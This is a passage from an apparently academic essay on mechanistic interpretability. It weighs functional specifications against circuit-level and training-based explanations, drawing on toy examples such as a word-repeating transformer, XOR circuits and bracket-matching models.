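The fullest defences of functional accounts come from work on cognitive science, such as Egan's and Shapiro's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) discusses the closest position within interpretability, the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or control the network. A specification can often let us predict the network, and it also shows how to control the output by changing the input.

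*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues for explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims call for different explanations. It holds that a network has no single true division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it serves their purpose. Biologists likewise study ecosystems, organisms and cells without treating any of these levels as the real one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) similarly argues that the choice to explain a behaviour by neurons, circuits or patterns across many units is itself a hypothesis to test.

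Williams and colleagues still define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal mechanisms, so their pluralism is mainly about which level of mechanism to describe. It doesn't imply that a specification with no mechanism would ever be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the broader claim that different interpretability methods produce different types of explanation, which suit different uses.

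### A network that repeats words

To test these positions, suppose a small transformer learns to answer requests such as "dog 3" by writing "dog dog dog". The requests combine 50 words with the numbers 2 to 8, making 350 in total. Lake and Baroni's networks failed outside this range of numbers. Training leaves out some requests, including "lamp 5", although "lamp" appears with other numbers and 5 with other words.

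At least two kinds of network could learn to write a word n times. A counting network counts the copies it has written and stops when the count reaches n. A position network has learned a separate stopping place for each number, such as the third word of the answer for 3. Both meet the same specification within the training range.

| Question | Specification | Circuit | Training-based account |
|---|---|---|---|
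| Will it answer "lamp 5" correctly? | Yes, if the specification holds for untested requests | Yes, if the parts that copy and stop work for this word and number | Probably, since each appeared with many partners |
| What would change its answer? | A different request | A different request or a different internal state | Different training |
| Will it write a word nine times? | Unknown, because the tests stop at eight | Depends on how the network decides to stop | Doubtful, because training never rewarded it |
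| Why do networks trained this way generalise? | No answer | Shows what one network learned | Training favours reusing parts, if a theory of learning supports this |

For "lamp 5", a specification may be all we need. If the network has answered many other left-out requests correctly, that is good evidence that it will answer this one too. A circuit would add to the evidence by showing that the network copies "lamp" in the same way as other words, but finding it would take much more work.

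The dispute is about which causes an explanation should include, since several kinds of change could alter the network's answer. The specification implies that asking for "lamp 3" will produce three lamps. A circuit explanation also implies that replacing the internal state for 5 with the state for 3 will produce three lamps, even though the request is still "lamp 5". A training-based account cites causes too, because changing the training data could alter the answer.

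The position network has no stopping place for nine repetitions, but the counting network may succeed, depending on how it compares the count with n. If it subtracts one from the other and stops at zero, it should also work for 9. If it has learned seven separate matches between counts and numbers, it has no match for 9. A circuit diagram that shows only that the network compares the count with n would not distinguish between these two mechanisms.

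Even a complete circuit would not explain why networks trained this way generalise. Reusing parts takes far fewer entries than storing all 350 answers, but, as with simple grammars, researchers still have to show that training favours the smaller solution. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes that a theory of learning should explain how mechanisms develop during training, while interpretability supplies the phenomena for it to explain.

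Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes some answers of this kind. For example, they class a 2023 theory by Vikrant Varma and colleagues as non-ontic. The theory uses the efficiency of different circuits to explain why some networks suddenly begin to generalise. A mechanistic standard that excluded such theories could therefore leave the question about whole kinds of network unanswered.

We also can't tell from a training-based account whether the network counts, for the reason Kelly gave about training objectives. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, in which someone infers from a language model's training on token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does.

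### One behaviour, several mechanisms

A common objection to a mechanistic standard is multiple realisation, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a calculator and a brain can both add, and according to the objection, a description of either mechanism misses what they have in common.

Hu and colleagues reply that the common feature may be at a higher level than individual components. They cite studies in which an algorithm stayed much the same while the components that carried it out changed during training or between models of different sizes. Kästner and Crook appeal to a principle proposed by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, which implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should have similar functional organisation. The principle gives some reason to expect similar mechanisms in different language models, but less reason in networks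 that only repeat words, because that task is simple.

Multiple realisation also gives us a reason to examine networks' internal mechanisms. The counting and position networks have the same specification up to eight, but the difference between their mechanisms could make one succeed at nine and the other fail.

The objection is harder to answer when several mechanistic explanations fit a single network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for each of the two input pairs that should give 1.

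The network was small enough for them to examine every possible subset of its units. They found many circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and more than one valid interpretation of a given circuit. They also used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, each in several different places in the network.

A pluralist can't reply that these explanations answer different questions, because Méloux and colleagues held the question and the type of explanation fixed. Finding two circuits that can each compute the answer is harmless, since the network may contain two routes and a full account would mention both. Finding two incompatible algorithms is a more serious problem.

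XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs for interchange interventions. A task with more inputs might rule out more algorithms, although Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that more inputs won't help if the alignment map is unrestricted. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could adopt stricter criteria, require several kinds of evidence, or accept more than one explanation as long as each supports prediction or control. The last option conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that there is a single ideal explanation for a mechanistic account to match.

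### Simplified accounts that fail on new inputs

Mechanistic explanations usually simplify the network, and a simplified account may be accurate only for familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed this with small transformers trained to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}). The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The first layer computed how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used this to find the most recent bracket that was still open. The networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

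Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer by keeping only the directions in which its queries and keys varied most, a method researchers often use to visualise networks. With four directions, the simplified network gave almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements its predictions often differed, and because the original still got nearly all of these right, anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the network. Their analysis suggests that the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the network needed for harder strings.

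A different simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score, the predictions stayed close to the original network's except on deeper strings. The simplified network did slightly better on those, so an explanation based on it would have overestimated how well the original handles them.

They found a similar problem in networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on code in other programming languages, especially when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests one reason simplification can mislead. In a small network that computed an easy feature and a hard one, the two main directions were enough to identify the easy feature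 perfectly. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

A defender of mechanisms can answer that tests on new inputs showed that these explanations were false. The remedy is to require such tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes them in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must be localised, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notion of faithfulness is less demanding because it applies only to a given set of inputs, so an explanation could be faithful on familiar inputs and wrong on others.

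The evidence from altered tasks that Geiger, Harding and Icard cite also supports looking for mechanisms. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One task was to determine whether an item's price fell within a given range. They first located the variables the model used for ordinary prompts. They then gave it an altered prompt, such as one with a different currency format, and copied the state of a variable from that run into runs on prompts the model was known to answer correctly. If the outputs matched those the algorithm implied, they predicted that the model would also answer the altered prompt correctly.

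They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the currency was changed, the method scored 0.86, and the model's own confidence scored at most 0.63. When a task about which of two people received something used names from another language, the scores were 0.997 and 0.77. The method had the highest score on eight of ten altered tests.

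However, the alterations changed things like spelling, language and currency but left the structure of the tasks intact, so the results don't show that the method could predict success on new combinations or on nine repetitions. Huang and colleagues say causal methods did no better than confidence on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, probably because so little was known about the mechanism. They also found that some states in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. The model may compute these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

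### When a specification stops being true

The main objection to a functional standard is that we can't tell from a specification when it will stop being true of the network. For the network that repeats words, "write the word n times" and "write the word n times, but never more than eight times" both fit every test up to eight repetitions, so those tests can't distinguish them.

The obvious reply is to test more widely. We can easily ask the model for nine repetitions and see whether it gets them right, without knowing anything about the circuit. Williams and colleagues recommend behavioural studies that look for surprising results in unusual cases and for patterns in how a system fails, because these can be signs of a particular algorithm.

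Such a test could even distinguish the counting network from the position network without directly changing any internal activations. A transformer reads its own output as it writes, so a researcher can ask for "dog 3", replace the first word of the answer with "cat", and let the network continue. The counting network still writes "dog" three times, producing "cat dog dog dog", while the position network stops after the third word, producing "cat dog dog".

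But this success only partly supports a functional standard. A researcher who concludes that the network is counting has used behaviour as evidence for a claim about mechanism. A strictly functional account would only extend the specification of the network's behaviour to cover altered outputs.

Researchers also have to think of the right test. Trying nine is obvious, but a researcher would think to replace a word in the output only after considering two possible mechanisms. In a large model, the inputs that cause failure may be rare, and nobody may know what they have in common. Knowing the mechanism is most useful in this case because it can suggest where to look. If tests are easy to run and the relevant inputs are known, a specification backed by wide testing may be enough to predict what a network will do.

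### Scoring faithfulness and complexity

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a way to compare explanations by measuring their faithfulness and complexity. (Ayonrinde is one of the co-authors.) They start from the idea that a good explanation is a short description of the network's behaviour. If B is the behaviour, E is an explanation and L is the length of a description, then:

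L(B) = L(E) + L(B | E)

L(E) measures the explanation's complexity. L(B | E) is the length of the corrections needed to recover the behaviour from the explanation, so a more faithful explanation needs fewer of them. Gauderis and colleagues look for the least complex explanation whose error stays below a threshold the user chooses, rather than simply minimising the total.

They also require faithfulness for each component that the explanation covers. If f is what a component does and f* is what the explanation implies it does, the distance between them must satisfy:

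d(f, f*) ≤ ε

The user chooses the allowed error, ε, and the way to measure it, d. The measure can cover only ordinary inputs or also include interventions.

This seems to favour mechanisms, but much depends on how one divides the network. Under the definition, we can treat the whole network as one component. For the network that repeats words, "write the word n times" would then be a very short and perfectly faithful explanation for n from 2 to 8. If the inputs include 9 and the network fails there, the explanation has to be longer, perhaps listing where the network stops. A preference for short explanations therefore does not by itself require describing the internal steps.

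Complexity is also partly subjective. Gauderis and colleagues divide it into the difficulty of describing the components and their connections, which depends on the model, and the difficulty of relating those components to human concepts, which depends on the person. They replace this total with a measure that a computer can optimise, chosen to favour structures they expect people to understand.

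One proposal for finding simpler explanations is to restructure the network into simpler parts. The strict version requires the new network to preserve what each original component does. The version used in practice requires only that the overall outputs stay close. Restructuring could then turn a position network into a counting network if the two gave the same outputs on the chosen inputs. An explanation could be faithful to every component of the counting network and still be false of the original.

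The proposal therefore makes the dispute more precise but doesn't settle it. Researchers who require mechanisms can insist on components that exist in the original network and on a measure of error that includes interventions, while those who accept functional accounts can use a single component and measure error on ordinary inputs. Two researchers who agree on these choices can use the method to compare their explanations, but they still have to decide what they want the explanation for.
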